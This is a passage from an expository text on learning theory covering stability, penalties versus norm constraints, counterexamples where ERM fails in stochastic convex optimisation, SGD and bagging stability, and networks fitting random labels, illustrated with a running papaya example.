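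For p above 2, half the squared p-norm loses curvature as the number of weights, d, grows. Measured in the p-norm, (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(1/p), its curvature is at most 1/d^(1 − 2/p), which is 0.01 for p = 4 and 10,000 weights. In *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization*, Vary, Martínez-Rubio and Rebeschini (2024) consider losses whose steepness is limited in this norm, and penalise the p-th power of the norm instead. This penalty is only uniformly convex, which means it rises at least as fast as a constant times the distance from its minimum to the power p. Near the minimum this bound grows more slowly than a quadratic, but the constant doesn't depend on d.

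The weaker curvature slows the rate. In the notation of Wibisono and colleagues, ξ is now p, so the instability is of order (1/(λn))^(1/(p − 1)). Balancing this against a bias of order λ gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/p). Ignoring constants, this is 0.1 for p = 4 and 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for the Euclidean norm. Vary and colleagues prove that if there are more weights than examples, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. When ξ is 3 or more, the 2002 bound on the gap no longer goes to zero, but the later bounds still do.

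A penalty can also stabilise a choice among predictors that have no weights to shrink. In another of Bousquet and Elisseeff's examples, the learner returns a probability distribution q over base predictors and draws one of them at random for each prediction. It minimises the average training error under q plus λ times the relative entropy

K(q, q₀) = Σ q(h) ln(q(h)/q₀(h))

where q₀ is a distribution fixed in advance and the sum runs over the base predictors h. Relative entropy is at least half the square of Σ|q(h) − q₀(h)|, and this inequality takes the place of strong convexity in the proof. If the base losses are at most M, the result is β ≤ M²/(λn).

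This works even under 0–1 loss, because the loss averaged over the random draw can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose q₀ gives equal weight to two constant rules, "always tasty" and "never tasty". The minimiser then gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−R_emp/λ). With 51 tasty papayas out of 101 and λ = 0.1, "always tasty" gets a weight of 0.525. Replacing one tasty papaya with one that isn't lowers this weight to 0.475, whereas the same change would make ERM reverse every prediction.

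For N base predictors with equal initial weights, the penalty for concentrating on the best one is at most λ ln N, and instability adds at most 2M²/(λn) to the average excess risk. With the best λ, the average excess risk is at most 2M√(2 ln N/n). For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and M = 1, that is 0.074. The finite-class bound for plain ERM is 0.046 with probability 0.95, so here the entropy penalty makes the learner more stable without improving its guaranteed accuracy.

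## Convex problems where a bounded set is not enough

For linear predictors, either a squared-norm penalty or a limit on the norm keeps training error close to risk, however many weights there are. But for some other convex losses, there are problems in which ERM over a bounded set fails at every sample size, while ERM with a penalty succeeds.

These problems belong to stochastic convex optimisation. The learner chooses a vector w from the unit ball, which contains all vectors in d dimensions of length at most 1. Each example z gives every w a loss ℓ(w, z), and the aim is a low expected loss on a fresh z. For every z, the loss must satisfy two conditions:

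- It is convex in w.
- It is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving w by a distance a changes the loss by at most La.

In the special case of linear prediction with a convex loss, the loss depends on w only through the single number w·x, and uniform convergence holds over the ball at a rate that does not depend on d. In general, the loss can depend on all d coordinates of w at once.

### Records with missing measurements

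Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2009), in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gave an example in which each observation hides some coordinates at random. Suppose the newcomer wants to describe the typical papaya by d measurements, but every record leaves some of them out. An example is a list of measurements x with a list α of zeros and ones, where α[j] is 1 if the record includes measurement j. The loss is the distance between w and x over the measurements in the record:

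ℓ(w, (x, α)) = √(Σ α[j] × (w[j] − x[j])²)

This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. Now suppose that every papaya has x = 0, and that a record includes each measurement with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The best w is 0, with a risk of 0. Two records of four measurements might look like this:

| | Measurement 1 | Measurement 2 | Measurement 3 | Measurement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 0 | 0 | missing | missing |
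| Second record | 0 | missing | 0 | missing |

Neither record includes measurement 4, so w = (0, 0, 0, 1) fits both perfectly. But half of all new records include it, and w has a loss of 1 on each of those, so its risk is 1/2.

A given measurement is missing from all n records with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If there are 2ⁿ measurements, the probability that at least one is missing from all of them is

1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) > 1 − 1/e

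or more than 0.63. With infinitely many measurements, there is always one that no record includes. ERM can then return a vector with zero training error and a risk of 1/2, however many records the newcomer collects.

A linear predictor can also have a large weight in a direction that the training inputs never test. This does less harm, because an input of length 1 can't test many directions strongly when its squared components add up to 1, whereas a papaya record tests about half of all directions at full strength.

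The origin, w = 0, also has zero training error, so an ERM rule that prefers short vectors would do well here. To remove this escape, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to every loss:

0.01 × Σ 2⁻ʲ × (w[j] − 1)²

With infinitely many measurements, ERM now fails whatever its preferences:

1. The new term is strictly convex, so there is only one minimiser.
2. If no record includes measurement j, only the new term depends on w[j]. Without the limit on length, the minimiser would set w[j] to 1 and have a length of at least 1. With the limit, it therefore lies on the surface of the ball, at length exactly 1.
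3. For a vector of length 1, Σ α[j]w[j]² lies between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large. Its average over fresh records is 1/2, so the risk is at least 1/2.
4. The origin has a risk of only 0.01.

The excess risk is at least 0.49 for every n, but the minimiser's training error is barely lower than the origin's. With ten records, there is a 91 per cent chance that each of the first 100 measurements appears. If they all do, the origin's training error is within 10⁻³² of the minimum, a difference too small to show up in ordinary computer arithmetic.

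### Penalty against constraint

A squared-norm penalty makes this problem learnable. The stability proof for penalties needs only a convex loss of limited steepness, so with λ = 1/√n the average excess risk is again at most 2/√n, even with infinitely many measurements.

In the version with the extra term, the penalty shrinks the coordinates that the data don't determine. If no record includes measurement 100, the extra term alone would set w[100] to 1, but adding a penalty with λ = 0.01 reduces it to about 10⁻³⁰.

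Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a tighter limit on the length of w can't do the same for every distribution if the limit is fixed in advance. We can see why by comparing two islands, using the loss without the extra term and again with infinitely many measurements. On the first island, every papaya has x = 0. On the second, measurement 1 is always 1 and all others are 0. Suppose ERM searches only vectors of length at most r. On the first island, it can put a weight of r on a measurement that no record includes, which gives a risk of r/2. On the second, it can't raise w[1] above r, so its risk is at least (1 − r)/2.

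| Learner | Risk on the first island, worst ERM | Risk on the second island |
|---|---|---|
| Length at most 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Length at most 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Length at most 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Length at most 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Length at most 1, penalty with λ = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest possible risk is 0 on both islands, but every choice of r leaves a risk of at least 0.25 on one of them. The penalised learner finds the best vector on both. On the first island, training error and penalty are both lowest at the origin. On the second, raising w[1] from 0 towards 1 lowers the training error at a rate equal to the share of records that include measurement 1. The penalty rises at a rate of at most 0.02, so the learner sets w[1] to 1 if that share is above 2 per cent.

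For any one training set, limiting the length to that of the penalised solution can reproduce that solution exactly. But this length is 0 on the first island and 1 on the second, and the learner doesn't know in advance which island it is on. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast this with the usual account of penalties, which treats them as a substitute for a norm limit and relies on uniform convergence within that limit.

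Uniform convergence can't explain the success here, because the penalty doesn't restore it. A vector whose only non-zero weight is t, on a measurement that no record includes, has penalised training error λt² and penalised risk λt² + t/2. The difference is 1/2 at t = 1, and some difference remains however close the vector is to the origin.

The same vectors show how precisely the learner must minimise the penalised objective. With λ = 0.01 on the first island, a learner that stops within 0.01 of the minimum may return the vector with t = 1, whose risk is 1/2. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.01, the learner must get within 0.000004 of the minimum. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) uses this example to show that guaranteeing an excess risk of ε for an arbitrary approximate minimiser generally requires precision of order λε².

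### How many dimensions the failure needs

The hidden-coordinate example needs about 2ⁿ dimensions for n examples, so in a million dimensions it shows only that ERM can fail with up to about 20 examples. The best guarantee at the time, from uniform convergence, required on the order of d/ε² examples in d dimensions for an excess risk of ε, ignoring logarithms. For a million dimensions that is more than a million examples, so the number ERM needs could have been anywhere between the two.

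Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that the number of examples must grow in proportion to d. The proof replaces the coordinate directions, of which there are only d, with at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. Each example is a random subset V that includes each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss of w is the larger of 1/2 and the maximum of v·w over v in V.

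At one of these vectors, v, the loss is 1 if V contains v and 1/2 if it doesn't, so the risk is 3/4. The origin has a risk of 1/2, the lowest possible. Each vector is absent from all n subsets with probability 2⁻ⁿ, as before. If n is at most d/6, the probability that at least one vector is absent from all of them is again above 0.63. Such a vector has the lowest possible training error, 1/2, and an excess risk of 1/4. In a million dimensions, ERM can therefore fail even with 166,000 examples.

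Feldman also showed that several natural changes to the problem do not help:

- Smooth losses, whose slope changes gradually, still allow an excess risk of 1/128.
- Simple losses don't help either. With vectors taken from an error-correcting code, a computer can evaluate each loss in time proportional to d.
- A penalty on the sum of absolute weights fails too. Where all weights are positive this penalty is linear, so Feldman moves the example there and subtracts the same linear function from every loss.

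The last trick doesn't work against a squared norm, because subtracting a squared norm from these losses would make them non-convex.

Without the limit on steepness, ERM can fail however large the sample, even in two dimensions with convex losses between 0 and 1. Feldman's losses are zero over most of a disc and rise to 1 only in thin slivers at its edge. The edge has room for any number of slivers, so there can always be one where no training loss rises. Other algorithms still learn such problems using on the order of 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

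For Lipschitz losses, Feldman's lower bound on the number of examples that ERM needs is of order d/ε + 1/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this many are also enough, up to logarithms. According to *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), their result covers every solution whose training error is within ε of the minimum. In terms of n, the worst ERM has an excess risk of order

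d/n + 1/√n

Uniform convergence guarantees a rate of only √(d/n), and Feldman showed that uniform convergence can't be faster than this. The table compares the rates for 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| n | Uniform convergence | Worst ERM | ERM with a squared-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

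Even the worst ERM does much better than the uniform convergence bound. Once n exceeds d², which is a million here, the term d/n is smaller than 1/√n and the penalty no longer improves the rate.

### When every good fit is a bad solution

In Feldman's example, the origin is also an ERM solution and has the lowest possible risk, so a learner could succeed by choosing well among the minimisers. Feldman could not find a way to make the bad minimiser unique and left the question open.

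Burla and Livni answered this question in February 2026, in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every sample size n, they construct a problem in 6n dimensions with convex, 1-Lipschitz losses. With probability at least 1/2, every vector whose training error is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant. For 10,000 examples, n^(−3/2) is one millionth. This tolerance is still far larger than the differences that mattered in the 2009 example, where minimising the training error slightly inaccurately could be enough for the learner to succeed.

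In their problem, each example is a random number from 1 to 2n, so n examples leave at least half of the numbers unseen. An error-correcting code assigns a unit vector in 4n dimensions, called a codeword, to every way of marking the 2n numbers as seen or unseen. A loss like Feldman's is high near a codeword if that codeword marks the current example as unseen. The codeword that correctly marks the training set therefore has zero training loss, but a high loss on at least half of fresh examples.

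The remaining task is to make the training error prefer this codeword to the origin. Random linear terms can't do it, because they would have to favour a different codeword for each training set, and averages of linear losses converge uniformly over the ball. Burla and Livni instead use the other 2n coordinates to carry a message:

1. A linear term lowers the training error if the message records which numbers are in the training set. On fresh examples this term averages to zero.
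2. A link term adds a cost that depends on the message. Moving the other 4n coordinates towards the codeword for that message reduces the cost. The link term is the largest of many linear functions, or zero if they are all negative, so it is convex.
3. At the minimum, the message describes the training set, and the remaining coordinates point towards the codeword that does badly on unseen numbers.

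The losses are also strongly convex, curving upward at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = n^(−3/2). This makes the exact minimiser unique, but the curvature is too weak to make it good. The link term pulls w towards the bad codeword with a force of order n^(−3/2), while the curvature pulls it back with a force of λ times the distance it has moved. The forces balance at a distance of order n^(−3/2)/λ, which stays constant as n grows. The stability bound on the excess risk, of order 1/(λn), is then of order √n, so it guarantees nothing. With the usual penalty, where λ is of order 1/√n, the distance would be only of order 1/n.

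The proof's explicit constants guarantee an excess risk of less than 0.0001. This is small, but it doesn't fall as n grows, whereas the penalised learner's excess risk goes to zero.

For λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), Burla and Livni prove a lower bound of order 1/(λn^(3/2)) on the excess risk of ERM. This is smaller than the stability bound by a factor of √n. Ordinary sampling error adds a lower bound of order 1/√n. It applies to all these values of λ, because a problem with more curvature than required still belongs to the class. For 10,000 examples and without constants, the worst-case excess risk of ERM lies between these bounds:

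| λ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The uncertainty is greatest at λ = 1/n, where the worst case could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

There is a similar gap for approximate solutions. Every convex problem has a good solution whose training error is within order 1/√n of the minimum, namely the penalised solution. Burla and Livni leave open whether there is a problem where all solutions within some tolerance of the minimum fail, for a tolerance between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2). Their lower bounds also don't yet cover smooth losses.

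The result bears on the proposal that large models work because a typical solution that fits the data generalises, whichever algorithm finds it. In Burla and Livni's problem no such solution generalises, yet the penalised learner succeeds. Its success on every convex problem therefore can't come from a property that the minimisers share. But Burla and Livni's problem is a worst case, and a typical minimiser may do well on many others.

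### Stability as a test of learnability

Stability can explain learning in settings much more general than convex problems. Let the hypotheses and examples be anything at all, with losses between 0 and M. A problem is learnable if some rule's expected excess risk goes to zero at a rate common to all distributions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable exactly when some rule has two properties:

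- It is stable. For every training set and every possible example z, replacing one training example changes the loss at z by an amount whose average over the n positions goes to zero.
- It asymptotically minimises empirical risk. Its expected training error approaches the lowest in the class at a rate common to all distributions.

These properties are sufficient because the expected excess risk is at most the stability bound plus the expected gap between the rule's training error and the lowest possible training error. The proof that they are also necessary turns any successful rule into a stable one by running it on only √n of the n examples. With 10,000 examples, the new rule uses 100, so replacing an example can change its output at only 1 per cent of positions. In general, the average change in loss is at most M/√n. The new rule still succeeds, though more slowly, and its training error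 is close to its risk because it does not use most of the training examples.

The new rule's training error must also be close to the lowest in the class. For this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that in any learnable problem the lowest training error approaches the lowest risk, even if ERM itself fails:

1. Treat the training set as a distribution, and draw a few examples from it at random. The successful rule works under every distribution, including this one, so it finds a hypothesis with nearly the lowest training error.
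2. If the draws are few, they are probably all different. With 32 draws from a million examples, the chance of a repeat is about 0.0005. The draws then look like an ordinary sample from the true distribution, so the same hypothesis also has nearly the lowest risk.
3. Most training examples played no part in choosing this hypothesis, so its training error is close to its risk. The lowest training error is therefore close to the lowest risk.

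In the hidden-coordinate problem without the extra term, both are exactly 0. The training error shows how low the risk can go, but not which vector attains that minimum.

The theorem gives poor rates. If the original rule has an excess risk of 1/√n, then with a million examples the theorem only guarantees that the new rule's training error is within about 0.54 of the minimum, plus a smaller term that depends on M. The construction shows that a suitable stable rule exists, but it is not practical to use.

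Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, had earlier proved a version based on removing examples. They also showed that, for all such problems, ERM succeeds under all distributions exactly when it has pointwise hypothesis stability under all of them, which Mukherjee and colleagues had already established for supervised learning. If ERM succeeds, its excess risk goes to zero, and the argument with repeated draws shows that its training error approaches the lowest risk. As in supervised learning, these two facts imply that ERM is stable, but here the proof doesn't need uniform convergence.

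A rule can also succeed without being stable. Suppose the newcomer must write down a finite list of softness values, and loses 1 if the next papaya's softness is on it. An empty list always has a loss of 0. One rule returns an empty list if two training papayas have the same softness, and otherwise lists every softness in the training set. If softness varies continuously, no two papayas match, so the rule's list has a training error of 1 but a risk of 0. If only a few values are possible, some softness soon repeats and the rule returns the empty list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this rule learns under every distribution, although it is unstable and its training error can be as far from the minimum as possible.

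A stronger theorem holds for rules that may choose their hypotheses at random. Every learnable problem has such a rule that comes close to the lowest training error on every training set and whose expected loss changes little whichever example is replaced. Random choice makes the expected loss a linear function of the probabilities of choosing each hypothesis, even when the original loss has jumps. In convex problems the learner doesn't need randomness, because it can return the average of the hypotheses and do at least as well.

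### Vapnik's theorem on strict consistency

These results seem to contradict Vapnik's theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for ERM to succeed non-trivially. Success is trivial in Vapnik's sense if, for example, the class contains one hypothesis whose loss is lower than all the others' on every possible example. ERM always picks that hypothesis, so it succeeds however complex the rest of the class is, and whether or not the rest has uniform convergence.

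To exclude such cases, Vapnik required ERM to be strictly consistent. This means that, for every threshold c, the lowest training error among hypotheses with risk at least c must converge to the lowest risk among them. Vapnik proved that this condition is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, which means that the largest amount by which any hypothesis's risk exceeds its training error goes to zero.

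ERM succeeds in the penalised hidden-coordinate problem without meeting this condition. Let the penalty be part of the loss, with λ = 0.25, and let every papaya have x = 0. A vector with a weight of 0.2 on a measurement that no record includes has a risk of 0.11 but a training error of only 0.01. This vector remains if we discard every vector with a risk below 0.1. The lowest training error among the remaining vectors is therefore at most 0.01 for every n, while their lowest risk is at least 0.1, so strict consistency fails. ERM still succeeds because the origin has a training error of 0.

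Strict consistency requires the training error to be accurate even for bad hypotheses. A learner only needs bad hypotheses to have higher training error than good ones, even if that training error is far below their true error. This problem is also not trivial in Vapnik's sense, because no vector is best on every example. The origin is best if every papaya has x = 0, but on the second island, where measurement 1 is always 1, the best vector is (1, 0, 0, …).

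## Stopping early and averaging in place of a penalty

A penalty makes ERM stable by changing the objective. A learner can instead keep the plain training error as its objective and either stop before reaching the minimum or average the results of many training runs. Neither procedure has to return an exact minimiser, so both may still work on convex problems where every exact minimiser fails.

Gradient descent starts from some weights, usually w = 0, and takes T steps. Each step subtracts η times the gradient of the training error, where η is the step size and the gradient is the direction of steepest increase. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of the loss on a single training example at each step, which takes far less computation. A pass is n steps.

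### Two runs that differ in one example

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that SGD is uniformly stable without any penalty if the losses are convex, L-Lipschitz and smooth. A loss is s-smooth if moving w by a distance a changes the gradient by at most sa. The proof runs SGD on two training sets that differ in one example, with the same random choices, and follows the distance between the two weight vectors:

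1. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both training sets share. If η is at most 2/s, this step can't push the runs apart. For the loss sw²/2, for instance, it multiplies w by 1 − ηs, which lies between −1 and 1. The same holds for every smooth convex loss in any number of dimensions.
2. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.
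3. The average distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step, and is at most 2ηLT/n after T steps.
4. The loss at any point changes by at most L times the distance, so

γ ≤ 2ηL²T/n

Here γ is an average over the random choices of SGD. If the step size varies, the sum of all step sizes replaces ηT. Full gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, so the differing example adds at most 2ηL/n to the distance each time. The same bound then holds without averaging, and the high-probability bounds on the gap apply directly.

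The total step size ηT thus plays the part that 1/λ plays for a penalty. If the run starts within distance D of a minimiser, the average of its weight vectors has a training error within D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 of the minimum. Averaging also halves the stability bound, because the distance between the runs grows from zero. With the best step size, Hardt and colleagues get an average excess risk of at most

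(DL/√n) × √((n + 2T)/T)

For 10,000 examples and D = L = 1, this is 0.017 after one pass and 0.014 after 100 passes. The best step size falls from 0.0058 to 0.00007, but its sum over all steps rises only from 58 to 71. More passes do no harm here if the step size is reduced to match.

### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by 1 + ηs, and these factors compound. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage with step sizes of at most c/t at step t. They also use the fact that SGD probably doesn't meet the differing example for a long time. In the first n/10 steps, for example, it does so with probability at most 0.1, and until then the runs are identical. By the time they separate, the steps are small. Up to constants, the result is

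γ ≤ T^(1 − 1/(sc + 1))/n

With sc = 1 this is √T/n, so T can grow faster than n, but the step sizes then sum to only about c ln T, which may be too little to reach a low training error. Full gradient descent has no such delay, because every example affects the first step. If that step starts on a ridge between two valleys, one example can determine which valley the run enters.

Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks on data sets that differed in one example, using the same random seed. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size typically halved the generalisation gap. When they put the differing example at the first step, the weights could move apart much faster, most clearly on the ImageNet photographs.

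### Losses with kinks

The hinge loss and the absolute loss are convex but not smooth, so even a shared step can separate the runs. With the loss |w| and η = 0.1, one step moves runs at 0.001 and −0.001 to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. The next step brings them back in this one-dimensional example, but in many dimensions each step can push them apart in a new direction.

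Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that this growth is still limited. Let Δ be the distance before a step of full gradient descent. At any one point, the gradients of the two training errors differ by at most 2L/n. Convexity prevents the rest of the step from adding to the distance at first order, so the squared distance after the step is at most

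Δ² + 4η²L² + 4ηLΔ/n

The middle term comes from kinks. Over T steps it adds up to 4η²L²T, or a distance of 2ηL√T. The last term contributes a distance of order ηLT/n, as in the smooth case. The resulting bound is

γ ≤ 4L²(η√T + ηT/n)

SGD satisfies the same bound. Bassily and colleagues also proved lower bounds on how far the weights can move, which match the upper bounds up to constants when there are enough dimensions.

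The usual choice for a single pass, η = 1/√n and T = n, makes η√T equal to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The learner needs smaller steps and many more of them. ηT must be at least of order √n to bring the training error within order 1/√n of the minimum, and η√T must be at most of order 1/√n to keep the kink term within that order. Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T at least of order n, so T must be at least of order n².

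Suppose n = 10,000, L = 1 and the weights lie in the unit ball. With T = n² and η = 1/(4n^1.5), the learner takes 100 million steps with a step size of 0.00000025. The stability term adds at most 0.02 to the average excess risk, and incomplete minimisation adds at most 0.02. The total is therefore at most 0.04, which equals 4/√n, and 1/√n is the best possible rate.

The output is then only an approximate minimiser. Suppose the training error is −0.02w for a single weight w between −1 and 1, so the minimum is at w = 1. A total step size of 25 moves w from 0 to 0.5, and the average over the run is 0.25. The training error of this average is 0.015 above the minimum. In Burla and Livni's problem where all near-minimisers fail, the failure applies only to vectors whose training error is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum, which is 0.000001 here.

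### What happens when training continues

If a learner keeps going, it eventually reaches that region. Burla and Livni proved that the decline begins much earlier. For full gradient descent with ηT above √n, they construct a problem in 6n dimensions where the excess risk is at least of order

√(ηT/n^1.5)

with probability at least 1/2, until it reaches a constant. The problem again contains a message that records the training set and a codeword that does badly on unseen examples. In a simplified version, each step shortens the remaining distance to a point halfway to the bad codeword by a fixed share, so the damage builds up with the total step size.

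The table compares this lower bound with the stability bound for 10,000 examples. It leaves out constants and assumes the steps are small enough that kinks don't matter.

| Total step size ηT | Lower bound on worst-case excess risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

Earlier lower bounds of this kind needed a number of steps exponential in n. The true value, which lies between the two columns, is still unknown, and the lower bound doesn't cover smooth losses.

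SGD's excess risk can rise more abruptly. During the first pass, SGD uses each example for the first time, so each gradient is, on average, the gradient of the risk. One pass with η = 1/√n therefore has excess risk of order 1/√n, even for losses with kinks. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that a second pass with the same step size can raise the excess risk to a constant. In their construction, the weights stay near the origin during the first pass while a few coordinates encode the examples. Once all the examples are encoded, the gradients move the weights to a vector that is penalised on half of all fresh examples but on none of the training examples.

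From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, for up to n passes. The best step size is then T^(−3/4), which gives T^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples and without constants:

| Passes | Best step size | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

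A learner that goes beyond one pass may thus need 10,000 passes to recover the guarantee it had after the first. The constants make this less serious, since for 34 passes or more the main step of the proof guarantees an excess risk of only about 0.00004. The guarantees are also better for smooth losses. With η = 0.01, L = 1 and two passes, the bound by Hardt and colleagues keeps the average gap below 0.04.

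Repeated passes over the data can help on ordinary problems. In linear regression with d weights and noise variance σ², *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that many passes with suitable step sizes reach the best possible rate, σ²d/(2n). The error after a single pass can exceed this by a factor proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Much less is known about non-convex problems. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, describe exactly how training proceeds over repeated passes for one family of models, when n and the number of dimensions grow in proportion.

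### Averaging over resampled training sets

Gradient methods need a loss with useful gradients, but bagging, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, works with any base learner. It draws many random subsets of the training set, called bags, trains the base learner on each, and averages the predictions.

ERM over the two constant rules reverses every prediction when the number of tasty papayas falls from 51 to 50 out of 101. Suppose the learner instead runs ERM on every possible bag of 51 of these papayas and averages the predictions, counting tasty as 1 and not tasty as 0. Tasty papayas are the majority in 54 per cent of bags before the change and 46 per cent after it, so the average moves from 0.54 to 0.46. The jump returns if the learner rounds this average to a yes-or-no label.

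Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a guarantee for every base learner with predictions between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of the training set in each bag, and suppose that the learner averages over all possible bags. For any training set and any fixed input x, removing an example changes the prediction at x by more than ε for at most a share δ of the n examples, provided that

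δε² ≥ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p))

The reason is easiest to see if each example enters a bag independently with probability p:

1. The prediction without example i is the average over the bags that don't contain it. It differs from the full average by C/(1 − p), where C is the covariance between a bag's prediction and the presence of example i.
2. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. Since the examples enter independently, each can account only for its own part of this variance, and the parts add up to at most the whole.
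3. The squared changes from removing each of the n examples in turn therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)), which is 1/4 for half-size bags. Only a few examples can have a large effect.

With 1,000 examples, bags containing half the data and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.07. Bags containing a tenth of the data reduce ε to 0.024, but each base predictor then learns from only 100 examples. Soloff and colleagues show that, for bags of fixed size, the condition on δε² is within a factor of about π of the best possible for a guarantee that covers all base learners. If predictions have no fixed range, ε scales with how much they vary between bags.

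A learner can't train on every possible bag, so it samples bags at random, which adds noise. To guarantee 2ε and 2δ in the example, it needs about 1,750 bags, more than the number of training examples. Soloff and colleagues consider such a large number of bags usually unrealistic.

A more basic limit is that x must be fixed before choosing which example to remove. If the base learner is the memorising rule, a share p of the bags predict "tasty" at a stored tasty papaya, and none do after its removal. In the worst case, then, removing one example changes the prediction by p. On the island where half of all papayas are tasty, the bagged learner has a risk of 0.5 under absolute loss and a training error of 0.5 × (1 − p). With half-size bags the gap is 0.25 for every n, which is half the gap of the memorising rule without bagging.

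The guarantee implies hypothesis stability, so it supports the leave-one-out estimate but not training error. To get uniform stability of order 1/√n for every base learner, each bag can contain only about √n examples, such as 100 when n is 10,000.

### Is this regularisation under another name?

For ridge regression the resemblance is close. Gradient descent with small steps on the squared loss, starting from zero, multiplies the unpenalised slope of the papaya scores by 1 − exp(−2ηTa), where a is the average of x². The table sets ηT = 1/(2λ) and compares stopping with a penalty, for the ten spread-out fruit and the ten from one crate:

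| λ | ηT | Spread-out fruit: penalty, stopping | One crate: penalty, stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.05, 2.30 | 0.190, 0.190 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.04, 1.29 | 0.019, 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.0019, 0.0019 |

For the crate, stopping works almost exactly like the penalty, because it too holds back the weights about which the data carry little information.

The same trade-off appears in more general problems. Feldman and Vondrak note that limiting the total step size also limits how low the training error can go. *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization* (Attia and Koren, 2022) uses a penalty to stabilise faster methods for smooth convex losses. Its algorithm nearly minimises the penalised training error, halves the penalty and repeats. If the original method comes within order T^(−r) of the lowest training error after T steps, the new one does too, up to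 logarithms, with instability of order T^r/n. If λ = T^(−r), the excess training error is of order λ and the instability is of order 1/(λn), as with an ordinary penalty.

The case against these procedures concerns their behaviour outside such problems. A penalised objective has a fixed minimiser, so more computation only brings the learner closer to a stable solution. Gradient descent has no such solution to approach, and running it longer can make the result worse. Burla and Livni note that tuned gradient descent and penalised ERM are both approximate minimisers, but still regard them as fundamentally different in important technical respects.

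One-pass SGD is the clearest example of learning that a balance between training error and stability can't explain. Vansover-Hager and colleagues construct problems where it reaches the optimal risk although its training error stays above the minimum by a constant. Its training error is then well above its risk, so its γ can't be small either. It learns because each step uses a fresh example.

Bagging is even less like a penalty, because it needs no norm and no weights to shrink. Soloff and colleagues cite work connecting bagging's risk to that of ridge regression in large samples, but the memorising base learner shows that the general guarantees differ. Early stopping is close to a penalty for squared loss and shares a penalty's trade-off for convex losses, while one-pass SGD and bagging work in other ways.

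## Models that fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well

Large neural networks often reach zero or near-zero training error without any penalty. A learning algorithm that fits noisy labels exactly can't be uniformly stable, and its risk exceeds its training error by at least the noise level. Yet many of these networks predict new cases well.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results without explicit regularisers.

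| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

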